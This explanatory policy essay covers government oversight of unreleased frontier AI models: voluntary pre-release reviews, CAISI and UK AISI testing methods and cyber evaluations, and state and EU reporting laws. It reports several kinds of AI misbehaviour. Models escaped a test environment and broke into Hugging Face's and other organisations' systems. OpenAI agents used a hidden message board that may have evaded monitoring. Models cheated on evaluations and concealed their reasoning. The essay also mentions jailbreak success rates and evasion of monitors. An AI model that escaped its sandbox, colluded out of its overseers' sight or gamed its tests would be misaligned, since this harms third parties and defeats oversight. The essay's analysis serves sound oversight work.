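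The critics want different things. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, complained of a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than President Biden's rules. FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had made a similar argument on the day the GPT-5.6 preview began. Representative Lori Trahan instead wants a bill that would make oversight more formal and place it in a civilian agency, rather than "buried inside the national security apparatus".

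Altman has defended the process, calling it "very productive" in an interview reported in Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. His praise is some evidence in the process's favor, since OpenAI had complained about the delay two weeks earlier. But OpenAI will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model, so his praise is weak evidence that the process is fair to others.

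### A model that nobody outside the company uses

All these arguments concern what happens shortly before a release. Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with a hidden model, finishes it on 1 January and starts using it for the company's own research. Birch plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 September. If it uses the full 30 days, the government gets access on 2 August, after Birch's staff have been using the model for 213 days. They would have used it for 229 days with a 14-day window, and for 153 days even with the 90-day window in the May draft. If Birch never releases the model, the period never begins.

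Birch could approach the government sooner, because the order lets developers ask about models still under development. But it doesn't have to, and officials have reportedly asked for models that are nearly ready for launch. That makes sense if they want test results that apply to the finished product, but it doesn't help an official who needs to know what Birch's researchers can already do in March.

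Axios reported, based on a leak, that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, and Nolan took this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a review would interrupt Birch's internal research for up to a month, giving Birch another reason to submit the model late. But the order lists protection against insiders among the conditions for the government's access, so the limit may apply to government employees instead.

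Notice timed to a model's release can miss earlier incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers traced the break-in to early May, when the agents were evaluating a model that Nolan still described in August as unreleased. If the framework had existed in May, OpenAI could have followed it exactly without mentioning that model, unless its release was near. The final framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents that a model causes before its release. After several such incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called voluntary reports from companies "insufficient" and asked for mandatory incident reporting and more visibility into internal use.

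A newer agreement may help. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House, promising independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). On 3 December, the companies and the leaders of Trump's AI task force agreed to an end-of-month deadline for hiring the auditors (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

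Auditors inside a company could examine a model months before its 30 days begin. But the accord is not binding, and the developers will hire their own auditors, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the trial. There is also no reported deadline for telling the government about an internal model.

Officials could ask to be notified when a company starts using a model internally, and wait to test it until it is nearly finished. Birch would have sent a short message in January, when its staff started using the model, giving the date, the model's intended uses and whether it had crossed any of Birch's own danger thresholds. The message would reveal few trade secrets and require no secure laboratory, though officials would have to define when internal use begins, which Kwon and Casper warn is often unclear. Officials would learn little about what the model could do, but they would know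 it existed seven months sooner.

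## Government testing of unreleased models

Officials would have to take Birch's word for what its hidden model can do or test the model themselves. Testing lets officials choose the questions, so they can reach a different conclusion about the model even when Birch's own results are accurate.

In April 2026, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests and found V4 level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek doesn't seem to have made up its figures, since CAISI got the same result when it repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA-Diamond.

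DeepSeek and CAISI had chosen different tests. V4 scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, not far behind GPT-5.5, a newer OpenAI model, which scored 96%. But CAISI also used PortBench, a private test it had built, in which a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44% on PortBench, and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek had never seen the PortBench questions, so it could not have trained V4 on them or reported a score.

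CAISI committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, much as the FDA makes drug companies name the outcome they will measure before a trial. It needed to because it isn't neutral about Chinese models. It is part of a government that wants American models to win, and it could easily have helped them by picking the tests afterwards.

Testers can also find faults that a developer has missed. In 2025, CAISI and UK AISI found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, and both companies published descriptions of the resulting improvements, according to CAISI (2025).

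### The American testing agreements

CAISI didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test V4, because DeepSeek had published the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights of an unreleased American model stay on its developer's servers, so officials can test it only if the developer agrees.

OpenAI and Anthropic made the first such agreements in August 2024. The Trump administration later renegotiated them to fit its priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* presents the arrangement as an exchange, with the government contributing security expertise and the company its experience of running AI systems at scale.

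The agreements cover tests before and after release, as well as joint research. Some testing can take place in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can join through a task force that CAISI convenes. Officials don't use the agreements to block releases, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. So at least a few officials have examined models that the public could not use, and a developer in Birch's position can show the government a model it has no plans to sell. CAISI did not disclose how many of the evaluations were of unreleased models, and we cannot tell from the total whether a developer withheld its best model.

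### What the developer still decides

Suppose Birch lets CAISSI test its hidden model. Birch still decides which version to provide and when. An early version may lack abilities that later training adds, and the customer version may be weaker than the internal one. If the model runs on Birch's servers and testers access it over the internet, they can't easily confirm which version they are testing.

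Birch also decides how long the testing lasts. When the Chinese company Z.ai published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026, CAISI took 22 days to complete a full assessment, with no developer limiting its access. An assessment of the same length would use most of the 30 days in the executive order, leaving about a week for officials to discuss the results and for the developer to fix any problems.

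Safeguards complicate the results further, because a test of ability normally scores a refusal as a failure. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, while others are refusals the model learned in training. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used American models for comparison, the testers had the screening programs switched off, but the trained refusals were still in place. CAISI says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that sometimes they don't.

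Testers need to know how to elicit a model's best performance. For its mathematics tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had published, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. With an unreleased model, the developer may be the only source of such advice. If it accidentally left out a useful instruction, the model could look weaker than it is without either side noticing.

### Levels of access

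A developer can open a model to testers to different degrees:

| Access | What testers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Use the model as a customer would | What customers can get from it, given its safeguards |
| A version without refusals | Ask for help with an attack and see the model try | Roughly what it could do for a thief, or for the developer's own staff |
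| Reasoning text | Read the working that the model writes before it answers | Whether it failed, stopped trying or recognised the test |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples | What an attacker who could retrain it might bring out |
| Weights | Run, alter and take apart the model on government computers | How it works inside, and how it behaves when the developer isn't involved |
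| Internal records | Read training plans, logs and incident reports | How the company uses the model and what it is building next |

Testing with ordinary queries is a good way to learn how a model responds to ordinary users. If GPT-5.5 refuses to help a tester write malicious code, it will probably also refuse a criminal who asks in the same way. But officials worried that the model could be stolen need to know what it can do once someone has removed its safeguards, and they can't infer that from a refusal.

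A model's written reasoning helps testers tell whether it can't do a task or is reluctant to. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows.

Having the weights is the best protection against a developer that supplies the wrong version, because testers can keep a copy and run it again later. It is also the hardest kind of access to get, because a developer's weights are among its most valuable secrets and each copy is another that thieves could steal.

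Tests of a finished model reveal little about the capability trajectory. A government could study a model's weights for a year without learning that the developer had already replaced it. To follow the trajectory, officials would need the developer's internal records or forecasts. Government testers have had some of this deeper access. UK AISI says it has attacked the monitors that AI companies use internally to see whether they catch misbehaviour, and that its agreement with Google DeepMind includes shared access to data. Neither arrangement gives UK AISI a right to read a company's files.

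### A test of Kimi K3

Most of CAISI's evaluations are secret, so the best public examples of its methods involve Chinese models. Moonshot AI released one of these models, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights on 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested it between those dates.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. One, ExploitBench, is a public test from Carnegie Mellon University in which the model receives software with a known flaw and has to build an attack that exploits it. The 41 flaws all come from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker take over the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

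The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model got ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven.

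The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The simulation they used has no human defenders, though, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure that there was a route through the network, which a real company would try to prevent.

The testers depended on how the developer ran Kimi K3, even though the model was already on sale. Because of its hosting arrangements, they ran only some of their cyber tests. They therefore based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate was less certain than those for other models.

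### Why a score is a lower bound

A score earned by legitimate means is a lower bound on what a model could do at that task. Breaking into a simulated network shows that the model can do so, but failing does not show that it cannot, because the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too few tokens.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5 on 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty and on simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts but failed to complete one on an industrial control system. An official reading these results would know that GPT-5.5 could break into at least one kind of network, but could not conclude that factories and power stations were safe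 from it.

Ten attempts are also too few to show that a model cannot complete an attack. If a model has a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An attacker who made 50 attempts would have a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Testers who set up the same test differently get different scores. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, CAISI tends to record lower scores than other evaluators do. It attributes this to differences in prompts, token limits and the software that lets a model use tools. An unchanged model may also be able to do more than its score implied if someone builds better tools for it months after the test.

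Scores can also overstate a model's ability. A model may have seen the questions in its training data, or it may cheat, for instance by finding the answer in a file that the testers forgot to hide. In July 2026, UK AISI reported on cheating in its evaluations of frontier models. An inflated score can't be treated as a lower bound on the model's ability, so testers have to read the records of what the model did as well as count its successes.

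### Testing without the developer's help

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can test the model without the company's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it controlled. To check its setup, it first reproduced Z.ai's published results on two tests. It then ran its own tests, giving models a budget of a million tokens for each PortBench task and each hacking puzzle, with the text a model wrote counting more than the text it read. Models could send up to 300 messages per ExploitBench task.

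| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39% | 48% | 71% |
| PortBench | 42% | 61% | 78% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 99% | 97% | 100% |

Differences of a few points mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in this assessment and 24% in the joint report on Kimi K3, which came out two weeks after CAISI finished this assessment. The large gaps on hacking and programming are more informative. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in capability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test.

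To reduce many tests to one number, such as DeepSeek V4's eight-month lag, CAISI borrows a method that examiners use to compare students. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts the abilities to a points scale. DeepSeek V4 got about 800 points and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The formula assumes that a stronger model is stronger at everything, which is only roughly true. For example, GLM-5.2 slightly beat Opus 4.8 at school mathematics but trailed well behind it at hacking. An overall estimate such as "eight months behind" doesn't show differences like that.

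The assessment also shows that a model's safeguards can depend on how someone asks. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, even when testers used published tricks for bypassing refusals, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. A user who downloads the weights can remove the refusals altogether, so testing with prompts shows only the minimum that someone could get out of the model.

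Others can repeat such tests. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 about level with Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, as CAISI had. CAISI published an assessment of the model's successor, GLM-5.3, on 17 September, and Japan's AI Safety Institute followed on 30 October with a finding that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), a Japanese news report.

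Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that comparison, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 and check the results for that model. Outsiders usually can't check a government's result on an unreleased American model.

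### The June pause in publication

On 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. The Journal cited unnamed sources, and its headline linked the decision to growing national security concerns. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the Journal's story as evidence of a fight inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much of that work the public sees.

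Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He agreed that the NSA's expertise was critical and that foreign governments might steal American technology or sabotage AI systems. But he argued that CAISI's findings helped researchers outside government, and that its reports on Chinese models helped businesses avoid unsafe ones. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

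Reports on Chinese models soon resumed. The centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), followed by reports on Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. It has also published guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. The Associated Press therefore overstated the case when it wrote in November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research".

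NIST's list of the centre's publications contains no report devoted to an American model since June, and very few from before then. One of those few covers a joint test with the British institute before a model's release, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so it must have kept most of them private before anyone told it to. The pause may therefore have changed less than the reaction to it suggested, at least for unreleased American models.

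There are good reasons to keep some results private. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help attackers and reveal to rivals what a company is about to sell. Developers might also stop supplying versions of their models that don't refuse requests if they expected the results to become public. These reasons are weaker once a model is on sale. The GLM-5.2 report included several American models' scores for comparison, apparently without harm.

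Secrecy most harms organizations that have no access of their own to unreleased models. The NSA can consult its own test results, but a state regulator, a congressional committee or a hospital's security team has to rely on published reports or on the developer.

### CAISSI and the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official cited coordination problems.

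A few weeks later, the Associated Press cited two former officials who said CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

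The centre was already weak. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, lasted four days as director in the spring, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST is now acting director.

The government's case for coordination is stronger than its critics tend to admit. Several agencies now help evaluate models, and a developer could easily get conflicting requests from them. Scattered knowledge also contributed to the FAA's problems with MCAS. And CAISI's findings may have more influence if its staff report to people who can act on them.

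Under the new arrangement, CAISSI still needs developers to hand over their models, and it now also depends on officials who have their own reasons to prefer some results to others. Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June. If the same offices oversee the testers, they can influence the evidence for their own decisions. The administration has also promised American leadership in AI, so it may not welcome a damaging report on an American model.

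There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding. The centre publishes findings on Chinese models but not American ones, which is consistent with the critics' fears but also with the ordinary confidentiality of voluntary agreements. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, partly because they don't know which tests the centre has done.

CAISI could publish a dated list of the models it has tested once they are on sale, while keeping sensitive results private. Nobody could then quietly remove a test from the record. Joint testing would also protect the results. When UK AISI runs the same tests on the same model, as it did with Kimi K3, a US official who wanted to soften the findings would need the British to agree. For an unreleased model, this protection works only if the developer gives both governments access.

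## Legal duties to report to governments

Officials can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. A law can instead require the developer to report certain facts by a deadline and penalize it for failing to do so. Officials then depend less on the developer's goodwill, although the developer still writes the report.

A promise binds a company much less than a legal duty does. The companies that signed the White House accord have set dates for hiring auditors and forming internal safety teams. But as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company that misses a date it set breaks no law. By contrast, a developer covered by California's law must report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. If a large developer fails to do so, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million.

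### Duties in force in December 2026

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

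In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers can sign up to a Code of Practice that sets out detailed measures for complying with the Act.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required some AI developers to report to the US federal government, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The 2026 framework for giving the government early access to models is voluntary.

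| | Executive Order 14110 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force |
| Who must report | Companies training or planning models above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of very large computing clusters | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | Providers of general-purpose models, with more duties above 10²⁵ operations |
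| Trigger | Training plans, test results, owning a cluster | Release, assessment of internal risks, serious incident | As in California, plus registration | Reaching the threshold, placing a model on the market, serious incident |
| Content | Training plans, security measures, test results | Safety framework, release report, summaries of internal risks, incidents | As in California, plus owners and contacts | Safety framework, detailed model report, incidents |
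| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services, and the public for some documents | Office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public for some documents | EU AI Office |
| Timing | Ongoing | Internal risks every three months by default; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Internal risks every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
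| Internal deployment | Covered from the planning stage | Covered by summaries | Covered by summaries | Probably covered, but in little detail |
| Maximum penalty | None in the order itself | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The thresholds are based on the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. In California and New York, the total includes later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't avoid the law by starting with a smaller model and training it much further.

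The maximum penalties differ greatly. A single $1 million fine would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 0.2% of it, while the EU could fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion €300 million, or 3%. Smaller frontier developers in California and New York must also report incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to do so.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This makes developers' statements more credible, because lying now carries a possible fine. But the ban does much less to stop a company from writing a short, vague summary.

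SB 53 also lets a large developer replace the three-month schedule for reporting internal risks with "another reasonable schedule" of its own. New York's amended act, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), requires the state to agree to any alternative schedule.

### The federal rule that Trump revoked

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Secretary to start requiring reports within 90 days from developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

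Companies had to report any training they were doing or planning, who held the resulting model's weights, and how those weights were protected. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the results had to cover any tests the company had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and models' ability to copy themselves.

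The order set temporary technical thresholds. A model counted if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The owner of a computing cluster had to report its location and total power if it could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second and met a condition on networking speed. The smallest such cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations at its theoretical maximum speed, and longer in practice because clusters don't run at that speed.

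Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry for national defence. This let Biden impose the rule without waiting for Congress, but it also meant his successor could end it without Congress.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required quarterly reports, including on training runs and clusters planned for the next six months. It had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

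Under the 2023 order, officials could have built a list of the largest models in training, so they would have known which companies to ask for test results. They lost that ability, and the state laws don't replace it. The list would have become less complete over time if developers needed less computing power to reach the same ability, as Barnett's estimates suggest.

### One hidden model under four regimes

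Suppose Birch, the hypothetical developer with a hidden model, plans a training run in August, starts it in October, and finishes on 1 January. The run takes more than 10²⁶ operations. Birch then uses the model only to speed up its own AI research. The company has revenue of more than $500 million and offices in California, New York and Europe.

If Executive Order 14110 were still in force, the Commerce Department would learn about the run while Birch was planning it or soon afterwards. The department would receive the red-team results once Birch had tested the model. The order did not explicitly require companies to report internal use, but it covered activities "related to" developing such models, so the department might also learn how Birch's researchers used the model.

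California would learn nothing about the training run. If Birch reported by calendar quarter, then on 31 March, three months after its staff started using the model, it would send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. SB 53 doesn't require the summary to include the model's name or test scores, or how much faster Birch's research has become.

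The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve specific dangers, such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model that escapes control. Birch could therefore honestly report a low risk without mentioning that its research had doubled in speed.

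Birch must also publish a framework describing how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines that word. Birch doesn't have to publish a report on the model, because it hasn't made it available to customers. Letting outsiders evaluate the model would not change that, since SB 53 does not count access given mainly for evaluation as deployment.

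New York would already have Birch on a register. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer must file a statement naming its owners and contacts before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. The register does not list models, so officials would know that Birch exists but not that it has a hidden model. They would receive the same kind of risk summary that California receives. However, New York's office can write rules requiring further reports, so it could ask for a list of internal models.

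The EU's position is harder to predict. Kwon and Casper argue that using an AI system internally in the EU can count as putting it into service, and that building a general-purpose model into such a system can count as placing the model on the market. The exemption for scientific research should not cover a tool that speeds up commercial development. This argument would be much weaker if Birch used the model only in California.

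If the model was within the Act's scope, Birch might have to notify the Commission as early as August, within two weeks of learning that the run would pass 10²⁵ operations. Otherwise, the AI Office would mainly have Birch's general safety framework, plus a report if something went badly wrong. Under the Code, a developer must submit a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper don't expect regulators to receive such reports for purely internal models, although their own argument about what counts as placing a model on the market suggests some might be required.

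No duty in force clearly requires Birch to tell a government that its research is speeding up. The Code of Practice calls for developers to provide estimates of when their models will reach certain levels of risk, but only for models it covers.

### The incidents disclosed in July 2026

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had got out of a testing environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed its own past tests and within days disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations since April, in three separate incidents, according to PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models*. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the models connected to the internet. The models had treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

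Anthropic seems to have learned of its own incidents only when it looked for them after OpenAI's announcement. PYMNTS doesn't report whether either company told a government before telling the public.

SB 53 probably did not require a report on any of these incidents. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
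- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the break-ins, or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. The OpenAI agents' hidden message board might count as getting around monitoring. For the category to apply, OpenAI would also have to conclude that the models had deceived it and that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's models apparently misunderstood where they were, so their behavior fits the category even less well.

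California's legislators narrowed the definition by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm, according to *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a committee's analysis of the bill. New York uses the same four categories, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped either. The EU's Code seems more likely to apply, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even when the developer never releases the model. The AI Office might still have to decide whether a break-in at another company counted.

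Even under a broader definition, California would not have learned of Anthropic's April incident in April, because the state's deadline runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. If Anthropic discovered this one in late July, a report would have been due in mid-August. Anthropic also could not have reported the incident if it hadn't kept enough records of its tests to find it later. Rohan Kodialam of the software company Sphinx AI told PYMNTS that companies should keep complete audit trails, which would make such incidents easier to find.

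Confidential reporting can also keep developers from learning about each other's incidents. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had published its own. If OpenAI had sent a confidential report to California, the state could have passed it to other government bodies, but Anthropic might never have heard of it. California will publish anonymised, combined information about incidents each year, starting in 2027, but that is too slow for a problem that several companies may have at once. A regulator that received a confidential report could warn other developers within days without naming the company.

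### Employees who can report omissions

Suppose Birch's March summary leaves out a worrying assessment of its hidden model. Some of Birch's employees can see the omission even though officials can't. SB 53 prohibits Birch from punishing or silencing certain employees who report it to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. To be protected, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that Birch has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk.

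If Birch then dismisses the employee and the employee sues, the employee must first show that the disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. Birch must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers also have to provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors at least quarterly. They don't have to share a report with a director accused in it.

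These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of Birch's risk team would qualify, but an engineer who uses the hidden model every day might not. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report lawbreaking, but that law is less helpful if what Birch is hiding is dangerous but legal.

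*SB53 APCP Analysis* records that legislators also removed contractors from SB 53's protections. That could matter in a case like Anthropic's, where staff at an outside testing partner helped run the tests and may have been well placed to notice the problem.

New York's final law has no whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Kwon and Casper write that even protected employees have to recognise a problem, understand why a regulator would care, and risk their careers. Whistleblowers are a good check on a deliberate omission that several people know about, but a poor substitute for routine reports, since most of what officials need to know about internal models is not scandalous enough to make anyone come forward.

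### Proposals for reporting on internal models

The most detailed proposal comes from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They list questions that a developer could answer in public documents or in the confidential reports that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code require. For Birch, the answers would say much more than a general summary of risks:

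| Subject | What Birch would disclose | What officials could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research and programming; share of internal computing used by such models | That Birch's internal model is well ahead of its product |
| Use | Tasks the model performs; how long it works without human direction; share of changes to training systems that an expert reviews | How far Birch has automated its research |
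| Safeguards | Monitoring methods; attempts to make the model fool its monitors | Whether Birch would be likely to notice a problem |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many employees have access; plans for responding to worrying behaviour | Who could misuse the model, and who would intervene |

Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally deployed if it does privileged tasks, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Under definitions that cover only models used exclusively inside the company, Birch could take its hidden model out of scope by selling a restricted version to a few customers.

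They suggest reporting test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. That would reveal a large improvement sooner than California's quarterly summaries, but Birch would still decide which updates were major, and a continuously retrained model might never have an obvious major update.

Companies already disclose some of this voluntarily. Anthropic reported that its staff's productivity was four times higher on average with Mythos Preview, and that it had used the model widely in-house late in the model's development. It also let David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks attacking some of its internal monitoring and security systems. Rein found several new weaknesses, which suggests that outsiders can add to what a company knows as well as check its claims.

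### Cost, leaks and a faster race

Reporting costs money. Complex tests of AI research ability need a lot of computing power and are hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues reply that developers already run the same tests for public releases. California and New York also exempt companies with revenue of $500 million or less from the more demanding duties, and either state can accept a federal incident report in place of a state one if the federal rules are at least as strict. Birch would still have to write several similar reports for different governments and pay New York a share of the cost of running the state's office.

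Leaks are a more serious concern. A rival would very much want to know that Birch had finished a new model, and a thief or a misbehaving model could use a description of Birch's monitoring to evade it. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only broad summaries, delaying some details, and sending the rest to regulators or trusted outsiders through secure channels. California exempts risk summaries and incident reports from public records requests and limits access to staff who need them. These precautions reduce the risk, but the information could still leak from any recipient.

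Disclosure could also speed up the race between developers. If Birch announced that it had moved half its computing power to automated research, Alder might feel it had to do the same. Confidential reports largely avoid this if they don't leak. Alder could still guess, but it already has good reasons to suspect that Birch uses its best models internally.

But secrecy makes reports harder for outsiders to check, and regulators may not be able to evaluate them. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York ask for summaries, not underlying data, and have no independent way to verify them. California's reports go to an emergency-management agency, and New York's go to a new office in a financial regulator. Both can pass reports to federal experts, but SB 53 does not require California to do so.

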